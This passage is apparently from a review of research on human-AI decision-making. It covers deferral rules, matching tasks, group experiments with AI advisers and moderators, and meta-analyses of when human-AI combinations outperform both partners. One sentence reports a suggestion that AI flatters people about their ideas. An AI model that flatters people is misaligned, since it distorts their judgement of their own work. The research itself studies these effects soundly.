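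They also show how to limit it. The designer collects past cases in which people answered without help, and counts those in which the person was right but the shortlist would have left out the correct answer. If there are *h* of these among *n* cases, the shortlist is acceptable when

(h + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the highest rate of harm the designer will allow.

With 199 past cases and a limit of 5%, *h* can be at most 9. The guarantee holds on average if new cases resemble the old ones and people who can find the right answer in a long list can also find it in a shorter one. A stricter limit can reduce accuracy. A limit of 1% ruled out the most accurate settings.

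This check is harder to apply to a wildfire because a different action changes what happens afterwards, so nobody can be certain how the person's own choice would have turned out.

Tuning ε also requires many trials and a score that everyone accepts. In one example run on data from the experiment, the bandit method used 30,000 games and began by trying ε at 0.25 and 0.75, far from the best value. Poor settings do no harm in a game, but a fire service would need a good simulator or would have to try them on real fires.

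### Leaving some of the matches to a person

Some decisions are hard to split into separate cases because the cases draw on the same limited supply. If a clinic gives one patient the last place on Monday morning, nobody else can have it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoMatch, a method for such problems.

For *n* patients, the algorithm estimates how likely each is to attend each available appointment. It makes the *n* − *b* assignments that maximize expected attendance without overfilling any slot, and leaves the other *b* patients and the remaining places to a person. UCB1, an upper-confidence-bound bandit rule, treats each value of *b* as an arm and learns which gives the best results.

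In the experiment, 800 people completed 6,400 tasks. Each task had 20 patients and ten half-day slots with two places each. The algorithm left between 5 and 20 patients to the participant, who had two minutes to place them. Participants saw a grid in which a darker green meant a higher chance of attendance. The researchers deliberately gave the algorithm poorer information. It received only each patient's type, one of three, so it used the average chance of attendance for that type.

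People alone did better than the algorithm alone, and the combination did best when people placed 18 of the 20 patients. Results were worse when people had to place all 20. The main reason seems to be lack of time, since participants left more patients unplaced when they had more to place. Those who always finished did nearly as well as possible even with all 20. The algorithm therefore helped mostly by reducing people's workload, even though it had less information than they did.

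The best division depended on the person. The most successful 40% of participants did best without the algorithm, while the middle 20% did best when placing 15 patients. For the least successful 40%, the best number was 18 if the researchers put unplaced patients into the remaining slots at random, but 10 if they left those patients without an appointment. A clinic would therefore have to decide how to handle unplaced patients before tuning *b*. The researchers grouped participants by their results in the same experiment, so some differences between the groups may reflect luck.

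CoMatch and the wildfire system can each be set to let the person or the AI decide alone. The best setting therefore cannot be worse on average than either of them, although it may be no better. This guarantee applies only once the bandit has found the best setting and while people and cases stay much the same. CoMatch also requires information on how each assignment turned out. The researchers could calculate this from probabilities they had set themselves, but a clinic would have to wait to see who attended.

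### From one person to a group that must agree

None of these experiments involved a group that had to agree on an answer. To use deferral, a group would need a record of its joint answers, because it may do better or worse than its members working separately. Such records are short. In the thirty-team experiment, for example, each team answered only 45 questions.

The rule could instead keep a record for each member and send each case to whoever is most likely to get it right. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests such a rule on pictures labelled by people. The researchers divided these people into three groups and treated each group as one expert, and the rule learned to send pictures to the more suitable experts. Keeping separate records takes less data than keeping a record of joint answers, but the group loses anything its members could have worked out together.

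When an AI shortlists the options, the group still discusses those that remain. In the opening quiz, an AI could strike out the least likely answers and let the team debate the rest. But if it struck out the correct answer, all four members would lose that option, and a member who knew it was correct would have no chance to persuade the others.

The best setting for a group may also differ from the best one for its members. A group that is more accurate than its average member needs less help, which favours longer shortlists. But reaching agreement takes time, which favours leaving more to the AI. If individuals could not place 20 patients in two minutes, four people who had to agree on every placement would place even fewer. Only trials with whole groups can show which effect is larger.

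A group also has to agree on what to maximise. The bandit methods look for the highest average score, as a risk-neutral person would. A group that dislikes losses could count each lost point two or three times when tuning the system, but its members may disagree about how much losses matter. Judgemental questions, such as which painting to hang, have no score for tuning the system, but an AI could still suggest a shortlist.

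Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, argue that synergy is rare partly because designers concentrate on explanations, trust and screens, and neglect other choices. Several of these choices matter for groups:

- The AI can recommend an answer, present information, or criticise what the group proposes.
- It can act as a peer, a coach, or a provocateur that challenges assumptions.
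- It can speak up unprompted or wait for a question.
- It can contribute continuously, now and then, or by revealing information gradually.

The paper, which grew out of a series of workshops, suggests alternatives to giving every group a shortlist from the start. For example, an AI could stay silent until the members have recorded their answers, then remove options if they disagree or challenge the group if it is unanimous. The paper does not test which procedures work best, so it is unknown whether this would help, but the delay would at least keep the AI from influencing the members' first answers.

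Turchi and colleagues also stress the need to trace who contributed what to a decision. This matters more when an AI can remove options, because a group could otherwise take the blame for missing an answer that the AI had removed. If the system stored the members' first answers and the options the AI removed, the group could later count how often the AI had removed a correct answer that members had first chosen.

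## What experiments with groups advised by AI have found

Most experiments so far have paired one person with one AI. Groups are harder to study because a good result can come from the AI, from the discussion, or from both. To tell these apart, researchers also need to test groups without AI, individuals with the same AI, and the AI alone, but they rarely test all three.

### Does discussion catch an AI's mistakes?

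In a group, more people might notice a bad recommendation or repeat it. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 92 groups of two or three people with 93 individuals. Each group or individual read six profiles of criminal defendants, with details such as age, race and earlier crimes, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to assess this risk. Group members discussed each case in a chat window and had to agree on an answer.

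Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the profiles used. Groups and individuals differed more clearly in how often they followed COMPAS.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

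Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. The good and bad effects of this nearly cancelled out because the AI was right only slightly more than half the time. If it had been right 85% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have been right 69% of the time and individuals 61%, both well below the AI.

The last row is Chiang and colleagues' measure of over-reliance. It includes mistakes that groups would have made without the AI, so it overstates how often the AI misled people. The experiment had no groups without AI, so it cannot show either augmentation or synergy.

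In the chat logs, some groups began by discussing the AI's prediction, and some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to settle disagreements, as when one member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine".

Settling disagreements this way could account for much of the difference between groups and individuals. If each member independently chose to follow the AI 60% of the time, as individuals did, trios that went with their majority would follow it 65% of the time. Both members of a pair would want to reject the AI 16% of the time, so pairs that went with the AI whenever they disagreed would follow it 84% of the time. For the experiment's mix of 49 trios and 43 pairs, the average would be 74%, close to the 73% observed. The same calculation gives 77% when the AI was right and 65% when it was wrong, compared with 76% and 68% in the experiment.

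One finding counts against this explanation. Groups whose members differed in how much weight they gave to race and the seriousness of the charge presumably disagreed more than other groups, but they relied on the AI less. They were no more accurate than the other groups.

The one advantage of groups was a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, whereas the gap for groups was about 2 points. The researchers found no clear difference on their other measures of fairness.

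In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how well people use an AI's advice. They asked 128 pairs to plan three trips, each time choosing the quickest and cheapest of ten routes. Some pairs considered four factors, such as fares and journey times, and others eight. Some had exact information, while others had only ranges or probabilities for factors such as traffic. Members first chose a route alone and discussed their choices. They then saw the AI's recommendation, which was right for two of the three trips, talked again and agreed on a final answer.

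| Task | Individuals' first answers | Pairs' final answers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four factors | 76% | 79% | 67% |
| Eight factors | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| Exact information | 87% | 91% | 67% |
| Uncertain information | 45% | 51% | 67% |

Pairs with exact information corrected at least three-quarters of the AI's mistakes. They were right on 91% of trips but agreed with the AI on only 65%, so on at least 26% of trips they were right and the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on 33% of trips in total.

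Pairs with uncertain information would have done better by always following the AI, but they agreed with it on only 43% of trips. Even if the AI had been right every time they agreed with it, they would have rejected more than a third of its good advice. They also took longer to reach a final answer after seeing the recommendation, but the extra discussion did not stop them from rejecting good advice.

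Final answers were 3 to 7 points more accurate than first answers in every condition, but the experiment had no pairs without AI, so the improvement could have come from talking to a partner.

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, a study of logic puzzles by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, found that an AI's wrong answers misled groups less often than individuals, the opposite of the pattern in the COMPAS experiment. A likely reason is that some answers are easier to check than others. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the rest of the group why the AI is wrong, and a pair with exact travel times can add them up. But nobody can show that a defendant will not reoffend, so a group that disagrees has little besides the AI's prediction to help it decide. This could also explain why experienced teams in the quiz tournaments run by Gor and colleagues rarely gave up a right answer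 for an AI's wrong one. However, the experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied only how easily people could check the answer.

### Who should speak first

Natali and colleagues also tested whether groups should get the AI's advice before or after they talk. They gave students 19 puzzles, such as finding the odd pair of numbers in a list. Twenty-two students worked with the AI individually, and the others worked with it in groups of four. The AI was a mock-up, scripted to get the first nine puzzles right, to win people's trust, and six of the last ten wrong.

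All participants first answered each puzzle alone. Some groups then discussed it for a minute, gave a joint answer, saw the AI's answer, and had another minute to decide. Other groups saw the AI's answer before talking and then had two minutes to decide.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.4% |
| One person with AI | 69.1% |
| Groups that talked first | 75.0% |
| Groups that saw the AI's answer first | 78.9% |

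In the groups that talked before getting the AI's advice, a vote weighted by members' confidence would have been right on 50% of puzzles. Discussion raised accuracy to 58%, and the AI's advice and another minute of discussion raised it to 75%.

Both kinds of group scored higher than the AI alone, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the study does not establish synergy. It describes six groups, although its statistics imply seven. The tests also treat a group's 19 answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

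The study doesn't show which order is better either. Groups that saw the AI's answer first solved, on average, less than one puzzle more than groups that talked first, but their members had also done better alone and they had twice as long to discuss the advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that a group that has already agreed on an answer tends to defend it. Groups that talked first relied less on the AI, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Because everyone began by answering alone, the study doesn't show what happens when people hear from an AI before they have thought about a question.

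Only groups with AI outperformed individuals with AI, although the paper draws this conclusion about groups in general. Groups that discussed the puzzles without AI got 58% right, compared with 69% for individuals with AI.

### What the AI knows, and whether anyone can confirm it

In the experiments above, everyone in a group had the same information. Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study groups whose members know different things. In this task, members can identify the best option only by combining what they know.

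In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), 81 teams of students each chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. Every team member knew the best candidate's bad points and the other candidates' good points. Most of the best candidate's good points were known to only one member each.

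Members had ten minutes to memorise their notes and up to half an hour to talk face to face. Some teams could also type questions to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, now a very old OpenAI model. The researchers did not say how much information the chatbot had.

| Team | Teams | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25 | 28% |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 28 | 68% |
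| Two people and an AI with the third person's notes | 28 | 29% |

A team choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time.

The AI with all the facts recommended the best candidate. Most members had preferred somebody else, but every fact the AI gave was also in at least one member's notes, so somebody could confirm it. Of the 22 teams that had it list all the facts, 18 chose the best candidate, compared with one of the other six. This suggests that teams benefited from the facts as well as the recommendation, although teams that asked for the full list may have been more careful in other ways.

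The AI with partial knowledge recommended one of the weaker candidates because its notes, like each person's, were misleading. It also had some important facts that nobody else could confirm. Recordings show that teams with this AI discussed those facts more than twice as much as the other teams did, and asked the AI for its information more often. But they also questioned its answers more and trusted it less.

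Of the 22 such teams with usable recordings, 13 rightly rejected the AI's recommendation. But most teams then failed to combine the AI's facts with their own and chose a candidate that at least one member had already preferred. In all eight teams that found the best candidate, at least one member had preferred that candidate before the discussion.

Zercher and colleagues attribute this to social validation, the tendency to rely more on information that someone else can confirm. That is plausible, but the AI with partial knowledge also gave a wrong recommendation, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Testing an AI that shared the same facts without recommending anyone would help show which mattered more.

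The AI with all the facts produced a large augmentation, but there was no evidence of synergy. The researchers designed it to recommend the best candidate, so a team that always followed it would have been right. Nine of the 28 teams still chose another candidate. A printed list of all the facts might have helped teams just as much, but the researchers did not test this.

Two people and an AI given the third person's notes did as well as three people. But three people did barely better than chance, which left little room to do worse, so the result is weak evidence that an AI can replace a team member.

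### An AI that runs the discussion

An AI can also act as a moderator, helping a group share what it knows without recommending an answer. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with 281 groups of five. Each group chose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event, and every member's notes favoured the same wrong city. Groups had no moderator, a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, a human moderator, or GPT-4o. Neither the human moderator nor GPT-4o had any information about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it, encouraging everyone to contribute and keeping track of pros and cons.

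Groups with GPT-4o shared more information because their least active members participated more. But neither human moderators nor GPT-4o significantly affected the final decision.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with GPT-5 in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. In their experiment, 138 three-person groups each chose one of three candidates for a university post. After each message, GPT-5 rated how much it would help to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue for another candidate. It stepped in only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. It wrote to everyone together in some groups and to each member privately in others.

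All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a moderator (32.6%). With a moderator, the figure was 26 of 46 (56.5%), whether its messages were public or private. Participants liked the public moderator better, and some complained that the private one gave each member different messages.

Some of this gain may have come from helping members agree rather than find the right answer. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a moderator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Even with a moderator, groups left most of their private information unsaid. Of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without a moderator, 1.9 with a private one and 2.3 with a public one. Only the public moderator's effect was statistically significant. If moderators mainly encourage agreement,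 they could also help a majority that is wrong.

The two experiments may have reached different results because Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups and better-timed messages. Their task was also easier. Each member's notes pointed to a different candidate, so one person in every group started with notes that favoured the right one, whereas nobody did in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment. Having such a member also mattered in the choice of pilots. Of the 15 teams that found the best candidate with no AI or with one that had partial knowledge, 14 had a member who favoured that candidate from the start. A moderator may be better at getting a group to listen to somebody who is right than at leading it to an answer that nobody favours.

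The gain with GPT-5 was augmentation. The experiment did not show whether it was also synergy, because it did not test an AI that had all three members' notes. Such an AI could have found the best candidate by counting "exceptional" ratings. The gain may look like synergy when the comparison is with an AI that knows nothing about the candidates, but that AI could only guess.

### Replacing a teammate or adding to one

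*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on whether an AI can take a colleague's place. In the study, 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

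Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing how anyone had worked. The table shows how far average quality exceeded that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations, and the share of proposals ranked in the top tenth.

| | Proposals | Quality | In the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
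| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, AI raised the score of somebody working alone at least as much as a teammate did. But pairs with AI scored below the roughly 0.62 expected if the two benefits had added up. Adding a second person raised the score of somebody who already had AI by only 0.02. Giving AI to a pair raised its score by 0.15, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The experiment therefore shows augmentation for individuals but not clearly for pairs.

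A teammate may still help produce an outstanding idea. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an idea in the top tenth. Their advantage was statistically significant over individuals without AI, but not over pairs without AI (p = 0.19) or individuals with AI (p = 0.06).

People may also help one another choose among ideas. In one experiment, participants wrote five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that this may be because AI flatters people about their ideas, or because people understand an idea less well if they did not develop it themselves. The ideas chosen with AI were still better because the ideas were better to begin with.

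The AI also seems to have reduced the more dominant partner's influence. Pairs' proposals tended to be either mainly technical or mainly commercial without AI, but more of them fell in between when pairs used it.

None of this shows synergy, because the researchers did not test the AI by itself. Many participants took more than three-quarters of their final text from the AI, so it might have done nearly as well alone. Proposals written with AI were also longer, at around 900 words compared with 380, and their length may have impressed the judges.

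### Missing comparisons

The table shows which comparisons each experiment allows. An experiment needs both the first and third comparisons to show synergy. The second shows what the rest of the group adds to one person with AI.

| Experiment | Group without AI | One person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju | No | No | Yes |
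| Natali and colleagues | Some groups | Yes | Yes |
| Zercher and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Córdova and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the logic-puzzle study has all three, and it is by far the smallest. Detecting a modest synergy takes many groups. For example, if an AI is right 75% of the time and groups that use it are right 80% of the time, an experiment with one decision per group needs about 560 groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each group many questions, as the thirty-team experiment did, would reduce this number, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because answers from the same group tend to be alike.

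None of these experiments compared an AI as adviser, team member and moderator on the same task, and the models also differed, so the results do not show which role is best. The largest gain, 40 percentage points, came from an AI team member that knew the right answer. AI moderators that knew nothing about the options added 24 points in one experiment and had no clear effect in another. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study in which adding an AI that was better than people at the task made teams perform worse, because trust and coordination declined.

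The risks probably differ by role too. An adviser's wrong answer can settle an argument that the group should have continued, while a moderator can make a group agree too soon. To compare the roles fairly, researchers could give an AI everything the members know and randomly assign it to recommend an option, share only its facts, or only manage the discussion. They could also have the same AI decide alone, to test whether the group is needed, and give other groups the same facts on a printed sheet, to test whether an AI adds anything beyond those facts.

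## When combinations beat both people and AI across hundreds of studies

A single experiment with a few dozen groups can rarely detect a modest synergy, so researchers also pool results from many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made the first large attempt in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They went through 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept the 74 that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. These papers report 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several conditions or measured several outcomes. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI.

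The supplement to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) compares the combinations with four different standards, in Hedges' g:

| Combination compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The first row shows human augmentation and the third shows synergy, which was negative on average. A typical combination performed at a level between those of its two partners, much closer to the better one.

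The effects vary widely around the average of −0.23, so synergy is fairly common. About 98% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the experiments, not chance. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1 (variance 1.19). If they follow a bell curve around the average, about 42% of them are positive. This fits the raw results for decisions scored by accuracy, where the combination did better than both people alone and AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%).

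Journals may prefer to publish successes, which would make combinations look better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this bias for augmentation but not for synergy, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

### AI agents repeat the exercise

A synthesis like this takes a long time to produce and soon goes out of date. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, a synthesis of experiments with generative AI that AI agents carry out and update on a schedule. The agents work in four steps:

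1. Starting from 1,759 records that the researchers gathered in June 2026, a search agent looks up every paper that cites an accepted paper or that an accepted paper cites. This produced 15,495 records.
2. A screening agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, reads the titles and abstracts. It passed 2,403.
3. A reviewing agent, which runs on the more powerful GPT-6 Astra, finds and reads the full papers. It accepted 420.
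4. An extracting agent, also on GPT-6 Astra, records the averages, standard deviations, numbers of participants and features of each experiment. It found 1,955 effect sizes.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each of the last three steps, but they do not report how often they agreed with the agents. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company (Anthropic), check random samples of 30. Its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the reviewing decisions, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

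These checks are reassuring but small. If one paper in twenty contained a wrong number, a sample of 30 would miss the problem about a fifth of the time. The screening disagreements were borderline cases, but a 10% rate would mean about 1,500 of them among the 15,495 records. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar mistakes and call for larger independent audits.

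The results closely resemble those of 2024, although the two syntheses have almost no studies in common. The average augmentation is 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), and the average synergy is −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, include a measurement of the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments changes it to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

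Synergy does not seem to have become more or less common with generative AI, since the difference between −0.23 and −0.35 could easily be due to chance. Within the 2024 synthesis, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of progress. The newer result does not support that interpretation, although it covers a different kind of AI.

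### Why a stronger AI helps people but makes synergy harder

The relative strength of the two partners made more difference than anything else Vaccaro and colleagues examined in 2024.

| Who did better alone | Effect sizes | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |

*AutoAnalysis* found the same pattern for augmentation. Combinations did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when people were stronger (p = 0.007).

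Part of the reason is arithmetic. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse synergy by counting the cases in which each partner corrects the other. Suppose a person never abandons an answer that the AI shares. Their final answer can then differ from the AI's only when the two disagree, so the combination does better than the AI alone if

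cases where the person rightly overrules the AI > cases where the person wrongly overrules it.

It does better than the person alone if

cases where the AI corrects the person > cases where the AI misleads the person.

Synergy requires the combination to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. A stronger AI makes it easier to outperform the person, because it can correct more of the person's mistakes and makes fewer of its own. But it also makes it harder to outperform the AI, because the person has fewer of the AI's mistakes to correct and more chances to override a correct answer.

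Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the AI's mistakes are independent of theirs. When the two disagree, the person picks the right answer 70% of the time, whether that was their own or the AI's. The last column shows how often the person would have to pick the right answer to achieve any synergy.

| AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over person | Gain over better of the two | Right choices needed for synergy |
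|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 4.2 points | 4.2 points | 61% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 8.4 points | 8.4 points | 50% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 12.6 points | 2.6 points | 63% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 16.8 points | −3.2 points | 79% |

With a 90% accurate AI, the person and the AI disagree on 34 questions out of 100, and the AI is right on 27 of them. To do better than the AI, the person would have to pick the right side in more than 79% of these disagreements. Although the person's judgement is equally good in every row, augmentation keeps growing and synergy becomes negative.

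People may also stop trying to correct a very good AI. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", based on seven clinical case studies. They also found that synergy is still possible with some automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily, if people's mistakes differ enough from the AI's.

The arithmetic does not explain everything. In the example, a lead of ten points leaves room for synergy whichever partner has it, but the results from 2024 are far more lopsided. Larger leads for the AI are not the explanation. Where people were stronger, combinations scored 2.20 above the AI and 0.46 above people, which puts the AI about 1.7 standard deviations behind. Where the AI was stronger, the same subtraction puts people only about 1.3 behind. (These are rough figures, because the comparisons use different standard deviations.)

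Who makes the final decision may matter more. People nearly always made it, so the better partner was usually in charge when people were stronger, but not when the AI was. The cause may also be people's skill at telling when to overrule the AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggested for the bird pictures and hotel reviews. If the cause is who decides, letting a strong AI decide, with selective input from people, would help. If it is skill, people would have to get better at the task or at judging the AI.

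A strong AI does not guarantee augmentation either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which physicians scored a median of 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had access to advice far better than their own answers but made little use of it.

Synergy still occurs with language models. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested three arrangements, in which a conventional optimisation program gave its recommendation to a person, to a language model, or to a language model that then advised a person. The third arrangement scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the other two, which scored 0.484 (p = 0.0001). People in the "human-only" condition already had the program's recommendation, so the gain came from adding a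 language model to that help.

### Deciding, creating and dividing the work

In the 2024 synthesis, synergy averaged −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the creation average was not significantly different from zero (interval −0.09 to 0.48) because it rests on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide naturally into parts. A person can supply the idea for a picture and let the AI fill in the details, whereas in most decision experiments both partners answer the whole question.

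Another explanation is that people were better than the AI at creating things. On creation tasks, combinations scored 1.07 standard deviations above the AI and 0.52 above people, so people were ahead of the AI by about half a standard deviation. On decisions, combinations scored 0.22 above the AI and 0.65 above people, so the AI was ahead by about 0.4. In the newer experiments in *AutoAnalysis*, the AI was again well ahead on decisions, but people and AI did about equally well on creation. If relative strength is the cause, the advantage of creation tasks will shrink as AI gets better at them.

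Deliberately dividing the work between people and AI looks promising, but few experiments before mid-2023 tried it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* includes only three such experiments, with an average synergy of 0.22 and a very wide interval of −0.42 to 0.87.

| Task | How they divided it | People | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing patients' rehabilitation | Therapists commented on features of the case, then the AI gave the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
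| Classifying images | The AI kept the images it was surer of than it expected a person to be | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts | The AI wrote a draft, then a person edited it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

The first two produced synergy even though the AI was the stronger partner. In both, the AI or a rule built into it made the final decision or chose who would answer. This fits the suspicion that some of the losses come from leaving every final decision to the weaker partner. In the third, people would have done better writing the summaries themselves.

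In *AutoAnalysis*, divided labour was associated with both greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a finding to investigate further, because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Testing ten irrelevant features would give a 27% chance of at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as having tasks that are easy to divide.

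### Did people have a chance to learn?

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations of the AI's answers nor statements of its confidence made a clear difference to the results. An explanation might highlight the words that led an AI to call a hotel review fake. Synergy averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to them.

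Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this conclusion is premature because most participants never found out whether the AI had been right. They found that only 10 of the same 74 studies gave outcome feedback. A typical participant attended one session, had no practice, and answered about 30 questions without learning any of the correct answers, which left little chance to work out when to believe the AI.

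Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback. They fitted many statistical models with different assumptions about whether feedback mattered and whether journals favoured positive results, and averaged their estimates, giving more weight to models that fitted the data better.

| | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
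| All studies, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Among studies with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher when people also received feedback (interval 0 to 0.94). The data favoured models with a feedback effect over models without one by a factor of 21. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers.

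This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so even the best of the four combinations has not clearly produced synergy. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, only four of the ten feedback studies tested explanations, on tasks such as predicting reoffending and classifying reviews. None of the ten randomly assigned who received feedback, so the researchers who provided it may also have chosen tasks that suited people better. Adding other study features to the analysis one at a time never reversed the result, but with so few studies this cannot rule out that possibility.

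The figures could also understate the effect of feedback, because seven of the ten studies reported only an average over the whole session, which mixes answers people gave while still learning with those they gave afterwards. Berger and colleagues had question-by-question data for three studies, and found that people gradually came to follow a better AI only if they had informative signals. The experiments by Jones and colleagues on students and a persuasive chatbot suggest the same.

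### How explanations can help people without producing synergy

*AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with better results (p = 0.002), without taking feedback into account. That finding concerns augmentation, which an explanation can increase just by being persuasive, so it may not contradict Berger and colleagues, even though it seems to.

In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad and follows the AI in half of all disagreements, they will be right 80% of the time. If explanations persuade them to follow it in 80% of disagreements, they will be right 86% of the time. Augmentation rises from 10 to 16 percentage points, although the person has learned nothing about when the AI is wrong.

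Persuasion alone can never produce synergy. If somebody follows the AI at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy is a weighted average of their own and the AI's:

(1 − *f*) × 70% + *f* × 90%,

where *f* is the share of disagreements in which they follow it. This cannot exceed 90%. To do better, they must follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, which is what feedback might teach them. With an AI that is weaker than the person, the same persuasive explanations would make them less accurate.

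Other differences could also explain the two findings. *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI, which can give explanations in ordinary sentences, while many of the older systems were simple classifiers. In 2024, explanations made no clear difference to augmentation either, so the new result may depend on the kind of AI, or it may be a chance finding, since so many tests were run.

### Did people have enough information?

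Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a related criticism in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. This standard applied to 39 of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

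Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be delayed. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. A warning then means an 80% chance of delay if half of all flights are delayed, but only a 31% chance if one in ten is. Someone who expects most flights to be punctual is therefore right to book despite the warning. A researcher who counted every ignored warning before a delayed flight as under-reliance would be treating sensible decisions as mistakes.

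Participants also need to know how their decisions will be scored. In at least 25 of the 39 studies, researchers scored answers by a different rule from the one they used to reward participants. Someone who loses more money for one kind of mistake than the other should avoid the more expensive kind, even if that means making more mistakes overall.

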